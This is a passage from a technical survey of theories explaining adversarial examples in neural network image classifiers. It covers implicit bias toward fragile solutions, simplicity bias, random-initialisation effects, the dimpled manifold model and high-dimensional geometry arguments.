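The same steps with the signs reversed work for points with label −1. If each class makes up at least a fixed share of the data, the length of the whole move is at most a constant times √(d/m). In this calculation, more training points make the network more fragile because the effect of moving along s grows with m, while the length of s grows only with √m.

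By comparison, Vardi and colleagues prove that a network with at least one hidden unit per training point can withstand perturbations of length up to order √d at every training point, where d is the input dimension. Their construction adapts the example's robust network to points that are not exactly orthogonal, and it works whenever the inner products between different points are at most a fixed fraction of d. If the number of training points m is proportional to d and the inner products stay bounded, the networks that gradient flow finds can be fooled by a perturbation whose length does not grow with d.

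The theorem holds for any number of hidden units and any initial weights, provided that gradient flow reaches a low enough loss. But it limits the number of training points, m, to (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)). If the points are exactly orthogonal, m can be about a third of the dimension. Random points have larger inner products, and in 10,000 dimensions the condition allows only about a dozen of them. Vardi and colleagues also prove a version in which only the points with the minimum score have to meet the condition, but it is hard to know in advance how many of these a trained network will have. Both versions apply only to perturbations of training points, not test points.

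### One perturbation for all inputs and all networks

The attack uses the same vector on every training point and changes only its sign, depending on the label. This matches an effect other researchers had found in practice, the universal adversarial perturbation, in which a single pattern makes a network misclassify many pictures.

The direction of the vector depends on the training data but not on the final weights. A perturbation of the right size in that direction therefore fools every two-layer network to which gradient flow might converge on those data, however many hidden units the network has. This could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Different training runs produce networks that share a weakness because the weights of all of them are combinations of the same training points. The same small perturbation would not fool the hand-built robust network, even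 though that network fits the same data.

In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, perturbations made for one network fooled a second network far more often when it was trained on the same images than when it was trained on different images of the same digits. This is roughly what this explanation would predict, though Vardi and colleagues' theorem covers only networks trained on the same images.

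### Experiments outside the theorem's limits

Since the theorem allows so few training points, Vardi and colleagues tested whether the effect persists with more. They drew random points from a sphere of radius √d, gave them random labels and trained two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden units. The dimension d ranged from 100 to 1,000 and the number of points from d^0.5 to d^1.5, or about 32 to 31,600 points at d = 1,000. To get close to a KKT point, they trained until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, repeatedly raising the learning rate to compensate for the shrinking gradients.

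They then moved the points along the signed sum and measured the distance needed to flip the classification of every point whose score was within 10% of the lowest. This distance was well below √d at every dataset size. At least 92% of the training points fell in this range, so one small perturbation worked on nearly the whole training set. With as many points as dimensions, changing the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 hardly affected the distance.

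These results suggest that the limit on m comes from the method of proof, as Vardi and colleagues conjecture. They are weaker evidence that gradient descent produced a fragile network when a robust one of the same size existed. The known robust network needs one hidden unit per training point, so 1,000 units are too few for 31,600 points. A robust network with 1,000 units might exist, but nobody has shown that one does. Random labels also leave nothing to learn beyond the training set, so the experiments cannot show whether a network that generalises well would be fragile too.

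### Networks that generalise and are still fragile

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended the result to test points. Their data form k clusters, each with a label and random noise around a centre of length √d. The centres are nearly orthogonal. There can be many more training points than dimensions, as long as each cluster is likely to contain at least one training point.

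They proved that, with high probability over the training set, every KKT point classifies nearly all new examples correctly, even if the network has far more weights than training examples. But they also proved that a single perturbation with a length of order √(d/k) flips the label of nearly all new examples, provided that both classes have a fixed share of the clusters. A network with one hidden unit per cluster and biases of −2 also classifies the data correctly, but flipping its labels takes a perturbation longer than √d/8. So the implicit bias that prevents overfitting here also makes the network fragile.

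The perturbation now points along the signed sum of the cluster centres and no longer depends on the particular training examples. Networks trained on separate samples from the same clusters therefore have the same perturbation, as in Szegedy and colleagues' second case.

Frei and colleagues explain the result by comparing the KKT points with a linear classifier. In their setting, a linear classifier can separate the two classes with high probability, and a natural choice of weights is the signed sum of the centres divided by d. With these weights, the classifier is accurate but responds to movement in all k cluster directions, so a perturbation can exploit all of them. Near any given input, the robust network responds to only one direction. The KKT points are non-linear networks, but Frei and colleagues proved that they also respond to all k directions.

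If the centres are exactly orthogonal and the noise is negligible, this classifier is the most robust linear classifier without a bias, and its robust radius is √(d/k). Gradient training therefore makes a non-linear network roughly as robust as a good linear classifier, although the network could be much more robust. The units in this setting allow a strongly non-linear solution, but training ends at a solution that behaves much like a linear classifier, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues attributed near-linear behaviour to the choice of units.

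The data do not force a classifier to be fragile. The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the label of the closest training example. When the clusters are tight, this rule and the trained network both classify new examples correctly, but fooling the nearest-neighbour rule takes a perturbation of order √d.

The gap becomes large only with many clusters, and the proof allows many clusters only in very high dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, with noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, its conditions rule out even two clusters. With noise of 0.01 and exactly orthogonal centres, they allow up to 26. The constants in such proofs are rarely the best possible, so the effect may well appear in lower dimensions than the theorem covers.

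### Averaging features together

The KKT results describe a limit that training can take extremely long to approach. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead analyses a finite number of gradient descent steps to determine what each hidden unit learns. The data form clusters with orthogonal centres μ₁, …, μₖ of length √d, and noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. Each centre counts as one feature. The network starts from very small random weights, and training changes only the first layer.

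They proved that, with high probability, the incoming weights of every hidden unit with a positive outgoing weight become close to

λ Σⱼ μⱼ/d

where the sum runs over all the positive clusters and λ is a number that changes during training. The units with negative outgoing weights learn the corresponding sum over the negative clusters, and the biases stay small. So the network does not devote separate units to separate clusters. Every unit on the same side learns nearly the same average. Min and Vidal had conjectured this in 2024 for a similar setting in which both layers are trained.

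The resulting network is almost perfectly accurate on new examples. Its robust accuracy falls nearly to zero at a perturbation size of order √(d/k), while a network with one unit per cluster stays accurate up to order √d. To fool the trained network, an attacker only has to subtract the average of the input's class and add the average of the other class.

The earlier example shows why averaging keeps the weights small. Its small-weight network used 10,000 units, and the squares of its weights added up to 200 at the scaling that minimizes this sum. Two units, one for all the positive points and one for all the negative points, give the same scores with a total of about 2.8 and leave the network vulnerable to the same perturbation of length 2√2. The robust network cannot merge its units in this way because its biases keep the points apart.

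Li and colleagues' theorem requires the dimension to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters, so ten clusters would need roughly ten billion dimensions, up to an unknown constant. They say these conditions are probably stricter than necessary, and their experiments support this. With ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions and only 100 training steps, each hidden unit was about equally aligned with all five clusters on its own side.

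They also looked for averaging in CIFAR-10, after merging its ten classes into two groups of five. They took a network already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a small two-layer network and trained only the new network to distinguish the two groups. The new network's units again averaged over the classes in each group. But its inputs were features extracted by the earlier layers, so the experiment does not show that a network averages the same way when it learns directly from pixels. The averaging also depends on the labels, since Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds a robust solution when each training example is labeled with its cluster.

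### A preference for simple features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, 2020) had earlier found a related tendency in networks trained by stochastic gradient descent and its variants. They built datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly but differ in complexity. They measured a feature's complexity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone.

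One dataset has 50 features. In the first, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. In each of the other 49, the two classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. A network that used all 50 features could keep its boundary much further from the data than one that used only the first. Networks trained on this dataset relied entirely on the first feature, where the closest examples are 0.1 from the boundary.

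Shah and colleagues showed this by randomising one set of features at a time in the test data and leaving the rest unchanged. The networks did no better than chance when the simple feature was randomised, but performed as well as before when all 49 complex features were. The result held for different architectures and optimisers, and they proved a version of it for networks with one hidden layer.

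Another version of the test used images with an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The networks relied only on the digit, so an attacker who can alter the digit can fool them without changing the photograph.

Networks rely on a single feature here but combine all the available ones in feature averaging because the datasets differ. In Shah and colleagues' data, every input contains every feature, so the simplest one is sufficient. In the clustered data, each input belongs to one cluster, and a network that ignored some clusters would misclassify their members, so the simplest solution that works is an average over clusters. In both cases, training produced a nearly straight boundary when a more complicated one would have been further from the data.

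It is unclear how far this explains adversarial examples in ordinary photographs, because researchers have no agreed way to list a photograph's features or rank them by simplicity. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work relied on partly artificial datasets for this reason. They give a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues present the wider claim as a conjecture.

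### The optimiser or the preference for small weights?

In the proofs by Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues, gradients matter only because they lead training to a KKT point. The rest of each proof applies to any network that meets the KKT conditions. The weights that minimise ‖θ‖² while giving every training point a score of at least 1 also meet these conditions, so a gradient-free search that found those weights would also produce a fragile network.

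Weight decay has a similar effect. Engineers often add a penalty (μ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss to discourage large weights. At a minimum of the penalised loss, wherever the derivatives exist, they must be zero, which gives

θ = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ∇N(xᵢ)

where ∇N(xᵢ) is the derivative of the score with respect to the weights, and λᵢ is the steepness of the loss at point i divided by μ. The weights at a KKT point have the same form. The difference is that every training point now has some influence, although the lowest-scoring points dominate when the penalty is weak. An optimiser that reached this minimum without computing a single gradient would end up with the same weights.

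The loss also matters. The logistic loss has an exponential tail, which leads gradient flow towards a large parameter margin. Vardi notes that losses with a differently shaped tail produce a different implicit bias. The logistic loss is not inherently lower for the fragile network than for the robust one, since scaling up either network's weights far enough brings it arbitrarily close to zero.

Changing the objective to include robustness can also lead gradient descent to a more robust solution, at least for linear models. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses adversarial training of linear classifiers with the logistic loss and ℓ∞ perturbations. In this setting, gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin after perturbation.

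On these data, gradient descent selects fragile networks because of a bias that other optimisers could share. Replacing gradient descent would help only if the new method lacked this bias or favoured robust networks. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether such an optimiser exists. Li and colleagues' theorem depends more on gradient descent because its proof tracks the steps taken from small initial weights, but a method that reached the same averages by different steps would produce equally fragile networks.

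### From two layers to large networks

The KKT theorem covers ReLU networks of any depth, including convolutional ones, if they are homogeneous. That condition excludes networks with biases after the first hidden layer and networks with skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers. Many modern image classifiers have skip connections, and Vardi wrote in 2022 that the implicit bias of such networks was not well understood. Frei and colleagues cite an extension of the margin result to a broader family called quasi-homogeneous networks.

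Some practical evidence suggests that trained networks nearly meet the KKT conditions. *ImpMIA* (2025), which uses these conditions to test whether an example was in a network's training set, describes earlier attacks that used them to recover dozens of training images almost pixel for pixel. This would be hard if the conditions described the networks badly. But the attacks worked only with datasets of up to a few thousand examples and mostly with simple, fully connected networks.

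The fragility argument might not apply to deeper networks, even those that satisfy the KKT conditions exactly. The proofs rely on each hidden unit's incoming weights being a combination of training inputs, which in a deeper network is true only of the first layer. Later layers combine features that change during training, and those features need not be nearly orthogonal even if the inputs are. Vardi and colleagues list deeper networks as an open question.

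The size of the effect is another difficulty. For data with k clusters, the gap between the robust radius that is possible and the one gradient descent achieves grows like √k. Ignoring constants, ten clusters give a factor of about three, and a hundredfold gap would require around 10,000 clusters. This mechanism can therefore explain why barely visible changes fool image classifiers only if photograph collections with ten or a thousand named classes contain a very large number of distinct clusters within those classes.

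## Random initial weights are vulnerable and training may not repair them

The proofs behind the selection claim concern the network that training produces, but fragility may also come from the random weights a network has before training. Theorists have proved that tiny perturbations flip the output of most networks with random weights. It is less clear how much of this weakness remains after training.

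### The boundary of a random linear unit

Take a linear unit with d inputs that assigns each input to one of two classes by the sign of w·x. Suppose that each weight comes independently from a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, the usual scale for initial weights. The whole weight vector then has a length close to 1. For any fixed input x, the output is a sum of d random terms that mostly cancel, so its typical size is only ‖x‖/√d. Dividing by the length of w gives the ℓ2 distance to the boundary:

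|w·x| / ‖w‖₂ ≈ ‖x‖/√d

Many image classifiers take colour pictures of 224 × 224 pixels with three values per pixel, so d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. The boundary is therefore typically about 1/388 of the picture's length as a vector away. If the values run from 0 to 1 and have a root-mean-square of 0.5, an attacker can cover that distance by changing each value by about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

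The boundary is this close because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to any given picture, so the unit hardly responds to the picture but responds fully to a perturbation along its own weights. Daniely and Mehalel note in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a perturbation of much smaller order usually fails, which makes ‖x‖/√d a natural benchmark for larger networks.

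A random unit's classes have no meaning, so flipping its output is not yet an error. The calculation shows only how close the unit's boundary is to the data before training.

### Why the argument extends to networks

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. They scaled the inputs to length √d, so the benchmark distance is 1, and showed that random weights have these properties with high probability:

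- The size of the output is at most a constant.
- The length of the input gradient is at least a constant.
- The input gradient hardly changes within any distance much smaller than √d.

Suppose the output is 1, the gradient has length 0.5, and the gradient changes by at most 0.25 within 10 units of the input. Moving against the initial gradient then lowers the output by at least 0.25 per unit of distance, so the output reaches zero within 4 units. A 224 × 224 colour picture has a length of 388 units at this scale, and 4 units is about 1% of that.

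The last property is the hardest to prove. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the input gradient changes only when a hidden unit switches on or off. Each unit's sum typically has size 1 before the move. A fixed move of length 1 is nearly at right angles to the unit's random weights, so it changes that sum by only about 1/√d, and only units whose sums were already close to zero can switch. Under Bubeck and colleagues' bound, any given unit has at most about a 1.3% chance of switching when d is 150,528. But an attacker chooses the move after seeing the weights, so the proof has to cover every possible move at once.

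A nearly constant gradient also explains why one gradient step is enough. Bubeck and colleagues say their theorems confirm Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity hypothesis, although the theorems cover only untrained networks. They add that in the ReLU case the attacker could use the same direction for every input. This direction is the sum of the hidden units' incoming weight vectors, each multiplied by the unit's outgoing weight.

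### What the theorems assume

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) began this line of research. Its theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. It guarantees that a perturbation of size ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, can flip the sign of the output. The proof shows that the gradient never becomes small near the input, but not that it is nearly constant. The gradient cannot vanish on its way back through the layers because a random layer that narrows this sharply can still produce outputs in every direction after many of the units feeding it switch off. An attacker who follows the gradient continuously will therefore keep changing the output at a steady rate, but the proof does not guarantee that a single straight step will work.

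Bubeck and colleagues dropped the narrowing condition for networks with one hidden layer, allowing widths nearly exponential in d. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) then proved that a single step works for any fixed number of layers, as long as the narrowest layer is not extremely narrow compared with the widest. The perturbation size in this guarantee grows exponentially with the number of layers. The paper also shows that if the number of layers instead grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network has a substantial chance of giving almost the same output for every input, in which case an attacker cannot flip its prediction.

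Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed many activation functions besides ReLU. They needed the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, because an attack that takes a single gradient step moves only in that direction.

They also give a case in which a random network resists small perturbations. Suppose each hidden unit outputs zero until its weighted sum exceeds 1, and the inputs are much shorter than √d. For a typical input, all the sums are then far below the threshold, so the network outputs zero, and a small perturbation doesn't change that. Vardi and colleagues' robust network used a similar threshold, but its weights switched on the right unit for each training point.

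These theorems cover fully connected networks, but most image classifiers have convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. In 2025, Daniely showed that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples, but at a greater distance and without a way to find them. In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel proved that a single gradient step of constant length flips such a network's output with probability at least 95%. For most pictures, this length matches the benchmark of ‖x‖/√d. They assume a fixed number of layers, limits on how the layer widths change, and smooth hidden units, which excludes the ReLU but includes smoothed versions of it.

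None of these theorems depends on the data distribution. Daniely and Schacham contrast them with arguments from high-dimensional geometry, which show that every classifier is vulnerable on certain distributions. A random network is vulnerable even on tasks for which a robust classifier exists, so the weakness comes from the network rather than the task.

### Input gradients before and after training

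Simon-Gabriel and colleagues studied both untrained and trained networks, and proved that untrained networks become more vulnerable as images get larger. The architecture hardly matters in their proof because the usual scale of the initial weights exactly offsets the number of paths from the pixels to the output.

Vulnerability still grew with image size after networks were trained on CIFAR-10 images enlarged by copying pixels. The attacks in this experiment changed each value by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of an 8-bit step. Because enlarging images this way is artificial, the researchers repeated the test by shrinking about 80,000 real photographs, which were 256 × 256 pixels and sorted into 12 classes. Vulnerability depended on size in essentially the same way.

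Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that, during training, the input gradients of the loss shrank on the training images and grew on the test images, which suggests that training did not simply preserve the initial gradients. Part of the growth may reflect rising confidence, since the loss gradient is larger when a network is confidently wrong, and the test loss was also rising. Vulnerability closely followed the test loss. Training past the point where the training loss levelled off still improved accuracy slightly, but it made the networks much easier to fool.

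### Weights that training never changes

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, point out that theorems about random networks do not establish how trained ones behave. They prove that, for one kind of data, training leaves part of the random initialization unchanged.

The reason is in the chain rule. For a hidden unit in the first layer of a fully connected network, the derivative of the loss with respect to its incoming weights is

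∂L/∂wᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xⱼ

where the xⱼ are the training inputs and each cᵢⱼ is a single number that depends on the current weights and the label. Every gradient step therefore adds some combination of training inputs to wᵢ. If a direction v is at right angles to all the training inputs, no step can change wᵢ·v, which keeps its random initial value however long training lasts.

In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are always blank, so the weights on them never change during training. An attacker can brighten those pixels so that their random initial weights affect the network's output.

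Melamed and colleagues assume that the data fill only a flat subspace with d − ℓ dimensions, which leaves ℓ dimensions unused. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units without biases. Gradient descent, with or without random batches, trains the incoming weights while the outgoing weights stay fixed. They proved that, for any input in the subspace at which k units are on, the part of the input gradient that points out of the subspace has a length of at least

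√(kℓ / 2md)

with a probability that approaches 1 as ℓ grows. If half the units are on and 90% of the dimensions are unused, this is about 0.47. If the gradient stayed constant, a perturbation of length 11 would then be enough to reverse an output of 5. For a 224 × 224 colour picture scaled to length 388, this is under 3% of its length. The perturbation also moves the picture further from every possible example of either class.

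A large gradient at one point doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists nearby, so they also constructed one. The attack moves the input along the signed sum of the hidden units' off-subspace weights, all of which still have their initial values. Apart from its sign, the direction is the same for every input, so this is another universal perturbation. Unlike Vardi and colleagues' theorem, this result doesn't limit the number of training points and also applies to test inputs.

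The theorem's constants are large, however. In the same example, if a quarter of the hidden units are on and push towards the other class, it guarantees only that a perturbation of length about 240 will change the predicted class. It also requires many more unused dimensions than hidden units. MNIST's 784 pixels would allow at most three hidden units, and a 224 × 224 colour picture would allow about 200. The theorem is therefore better evidence of how the distance to the boundary grows with dimension than of how large that distance is in a real network.

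This result is consistent with the KKT theorems, in which the first-layer weights at a KKT point are combinations of training inputs only. Those theorems describe the limit of endless training, where the learned part of the weights grows until the initial part is negligible by comparison. Melamed and colleagues estimate that training of any realistic length effectively stops once the lowest score reaches the order of (log d)², because the slope of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the scores rise. The initial weights can still matter at that stage.

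### How flat are real images?

Melamed and colleagues measured how much of the variance in two image datasets lies in a few directions. In CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each, 98 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 for 95%. In MNIST, 86 of 784 directions account for 90% and 153 for 95%.

This makes the images nearly, but not exactly, flat. CIFAR-10 has many more images than values per image, so hardly any direction is at right angles to all of them. If the images vary only slightly along a direction, a gradient step still changes the weights slightly along it. The weights along that direction will stay close to their initial values in a short training run but may move far from them in a longer one.

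Convolutional networks are a harder case, which Melamed and colleagues leave for future work. Each training step adds a combination of small image patches to the first-layer weights. A patch of 3 × 3 colour pixels has only 27 dimensions, and patches from thousands of photographs are unlikely to leave many of these unused. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did train convolutional networks on images that meet the flatness assumption exactly, because they enlarged the images by copying pixels, which adds no new directions. The networks became more vulnerable as the number of unused dimensions grew, as Melamed and colleagues' theorem would suggest, although the theorem doesn't cover convolutional networks.

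### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

If leftover weights are the problem, shrinking them should help. Melamed and colleagues analyse two ways to do this, and both keep gradient descent.

One remedy is to start with smaller weights. Standard initial weights have a typical size of 1/√d. Reducing this to 1/(d√2) limits the off-subspace gradient to 1/√d, so an attacker who leaves the subspace would need a perturbation about as long as the input. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, the initial weights would be about 549 times smaller than the standard ones.

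The other is ℓ2 regularisation, or weight decay. A penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size. The data don't push them back up, so after T steps they are (1 − ηλ)ᵀ times their initial size. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, shrinking them 549-fold takes about 126,000 steps.

Both remedies worked in small experiments. With 7 training points on a line in two dimensions, an ordinary network's boundary was close to the line, and either remedy moved it much further away. Melamed and colleagues also trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits reduced to 32 directions. The smaller they made the first layer's initial weights, the further PGD had to move the digits to change their labels. But when they restricted the attack to those 32 directions, smaller initial weights made almost no difference.

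Starting from smaller random weights makes the part left over after training smaller relative to the learned part, because training must still add a learned part large enough to fit the data. Rescaling all the weights of a finished network, by contrast, changes none of its decisions. Deep networks may not train at all if the initial weights are small in every layer. Weight decay avoids this problem because it removes the leftover weights gradually.

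The success of weight decay in this setting also limits what leftover weights can explain. Engineers already use weight decay widely, and a long training run should remove most of the leftover weights on flat data. The limit is clearer for Szegedy and colleagues' classifiers with no hidden units. With a penalty on large weights, the best solution is a combination of training images and contains no part of the initial weights. Yet these classifiers had adversarial examples, although the perturbations were larger than deep networks usually need. Leftover weights may therefore help to explain why deep networks are more fragile than linear ones, but they don't explain why linear ones are fragile.

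Transfer is also difficult to explain this way. The universal direction in Melamed and colleagues' proof depends on one network's initial weights. A network with separate random weights would have a direction almost at right angles to it, so the perturbation would hardly affect that network's output. But Szegedy and colleagues' enlarged perturbations also fooled a network of a different shape, which could not have had the same initial weights. Their original, smaller perturbations transferred much less often. Leftover weights could contribute to the smallest perturbations, which tend to be specific to one network, but perturbations that transfer must depend on something the networks share.

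### Boundaries that tilt

Tanay and Griffin had described a similar geometry in 2016 for linear classifiers. They measured the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between a classifier's weights and those of a reference classifier, whose boundary lies halfway between the average images of the two classes. A classifier can tilt far from this reference along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Its labels then stay almost the same, but its boundary comes close to the data.

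In one of their calculations, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the second direction changes only 0.2% of the labels but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical data point. If the data don't vary at all along the second direction, tilting can bring the boundary arbitrarily close to the data without changing any labels.

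They attributed strong tilting to overfitting. A lightly regularised classifier can use low-variance directions to fit the last few hard-to-fit training points, and in their experiments with support vector machines, the level of regularisation controlled how far the boundary tilted. Some tilting improves accuracy, but tilting past the most accurate boundary only makes the classifier more fragile.

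In Melamed and colleagues' theorem, the boundary tilts without any overfitting because the random initial weights already have components outside the space the data occupies. Under both explanations, penalising large weights should help. However, any optimiser that minimises the same loss closely enough would learn the tilt that comes from overfitting, whereas the tilt left over from initialisation depends on the starting weights and how the optimiser changes them.

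### Dimples in the boundary

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) give training a more active role. They adopt the common view that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. In their model, training first pulls the decision boundary close to this surface, usually quickly. It then more slowly makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that each training image ends up on the correct side.

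Shallow dimples are enough to fit the data if the network's output changes steeply as an input leaves the surface. Suppose the output changes by 10 for each unit of distance. A dimple 0.1 units deep then gives an image a score of 1. If the output changed by only 1 per unit, the dimple would have to be ten times as deep, and the boundary would have to bend sharply between neighbouring images of different classes. Steep gradients make the data easier to fit, but they also put an adversarial example just above or below every image. This would explain why adversarial perturbations are small and look like noise, since they point away from the surface on which all real images of the other class lie.

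Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on points along a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. They also report support from natural images. Nobody knows exactly where the surface lies for such images, so they approximate it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Their measurements therefore depend on how good the reconstruction is.

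The dimpled-manifold model and the later theorem place adversarial examples in the same location but explain their origin differently. In the model, training develops the steep gradients because they are useful, whereas in the theorem the first-layer weights that point away from the data come entirely from random initialization. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that test gradients grew during training, which fits the dimpled-manifold model better, but their experiment did not distinguish the part of the gradient pointing along the data from the part pointing away from it.

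### Adversarial examples along the data

Shamir and colleagues describe 2019 work by Stutz and colleagues, who agreed that ordinary adversarial examples leave the data surface but also identified some that stay on it. Stutz and colleagues regarded these as generalisation errors. On this view, an altered digit that still looks like a genuine digit is an input that the network has not learned to classify. Shrinking the leftover weights in unused directions would solve the problem if every adversarial example lay off the surface, but it would not correct these errors, which require a better fit to the data.

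Melamed and colleagues' experiment with 32 directions supports this distinction, since smaller initial weights did little against attacks within those directions. The attack in the KKT argument also stays within the data's subspace, because it moves along a signed sum of training points. A sum of digits may not look like a digit, so this attack can leave the curved surface of real images while staying in the flat subspace around it, where smaller initial weights would not stop it.

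*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports that networks trained against stronger attacks still had adversarial examples, but these were closer to the image surface. The paper conjectures that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt along directions of low variance, so attackers have to make changes that look more like real differences between images.

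### Would another optimiser remove the leftover weights?

On perfectly flat data, the off-subspace weights do not affect the network's output for any training input. Two networks that differ only in these weights therefore have the same training loss, even if one is much easier to fool. A method that compares networks by training loss alone, whether or not it uses gradients, cannot select for the more robust one.

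Some alternatives to gradient descent could do worse. For example, a search could make random changes to all the weights and keep those that lower the loss. The off-subspace part of a change doesn't affect the loss, so the search doesn't filter it out, and these random parts accumulate. If the off-subspace part of the weights starts with a length of 1, gradient descent leaves it at 1. A search that keeps 10,000 independent changes, each with an off-subspace length of 0.05, increases it to about √(1 + 10,000 × 0.05²), or 5.1.

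So if this part of the weakness comes from the initial weights, gradient descent is responsible only for failing to remove it.

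## High-dimensional geometry may make any classifier vulnerable

Several theorems show that small perturbations can fool every possible classifier on data spread widely enough through a high-dimensional space. On such data, a classifier is vulnerable whichever optimiser is used to train it. The theorems rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly every point lies close to any region that isn't extremely small. Even a classifier with a low error rate can therefore have an error close to almost every input it gets right.

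### Distances on a high-dimensional sphere

For any point on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, the squares of the coordinates add up to 1. If points are spread evenly over the sphere, a typical coordinate therefore has a size of about 1/√d. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 0.018. Each coordinate almost exactly follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√d.

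Now choose any direction as north. Nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, with 99.7% of points at heights between −0.054 and 0.054. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere and that its errors form a cap around the north pole. In a bell curve, 1% of the area lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the edge of the cap is at a height of

2.33/√d ≈ 0.04

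A typical point is near the equator, so it is only about 0.04 from an error. For comparison, two random points are almost at right angles, which puts them about 1.4 (√2) apart. On an ordinary globe, where d = 3, a cap with 1% of the surface extends only 11.5 degrees from the pole, and a point on the equator is about 1.27 from the cap.

Arranging the errors differently wouldn't help, because by the isoperimetric inequality, a cap has fewer points near it than any other region of the same area. Higher accuracy helps only a little. Cutting the error rate 10,000-fold, from 1% to one in a million, only roughly doubles the distance from a typical point to an error, to 4.75/√d, or about 0.086.

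### The concentric spheres experiment

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested whether trained networks behave this way. Their data lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. A boundary at radius 1.15 classifies every point correctly and is 0.15 away from each sphere.

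*Adversarial Spheres* trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. The paper then attacked it with a version of PGD that returns to the sphere after every step, so the correct label can't change. The nearest errors the attack found were an average of 0.18 away from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, though some may exist.

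Gilmer and colleagues also proved that, for any model, the average distance to the nearest error can't be much more than the cap calculation gives. For an error rate of one in 10 million, the limit in 500 dimensions is about 0.23. They trained 60 networks, including an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters, using three architectures and different amounts of data. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance was close to the largest possible for that rate, so gradient training hadn't put the errors unusually close to the data.

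It could still be responsible for there being any errors at all. To study this, the researchers used a network whose hidden units square their inputs. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

Σᵢ αᵢzᵢ² = 1

where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect exactly when all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. With an unlimited supply of new training points, gradient descent found a perfect solution. With only a million training points, most of the coefficients ended up outside the permitted range. The network still made no errors on 20 million random test points, because on a typical point the wrong coefficients average out.

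In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started this network at a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss on test data fell, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. They explain that the average loss doesn't directly track accuracy. Another optimiser that minimised the same loss could also leave the perfect solution.

Even on these spheres, robustness depends on the learning method. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a method that produces a nearly perfect robust classifier for them. The nearest-neighbour rule, which was robust on Frei and colleagues' tight clusters, fails on the outer sphere because a point there is typically closer to an inner point (distance 1.64) than to another outer point (1.84).

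### Theorems that apply to perfect classifiers

Gilmer and colleagues' bound applies only to classifiers that make errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved limits that apply even to classifiers that make none. They assume that the members of each class are spread out, so that the density of a class never exceeds V times the density of evenly spread points. They then consider a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the sphere. The other labels cover at least half, and nearly every point is close to a region that large. A random member of the class is therefore either misclassified already or within a distance ε of a different label, with a probability of at least

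1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, this is at least 86% even if V is a million.

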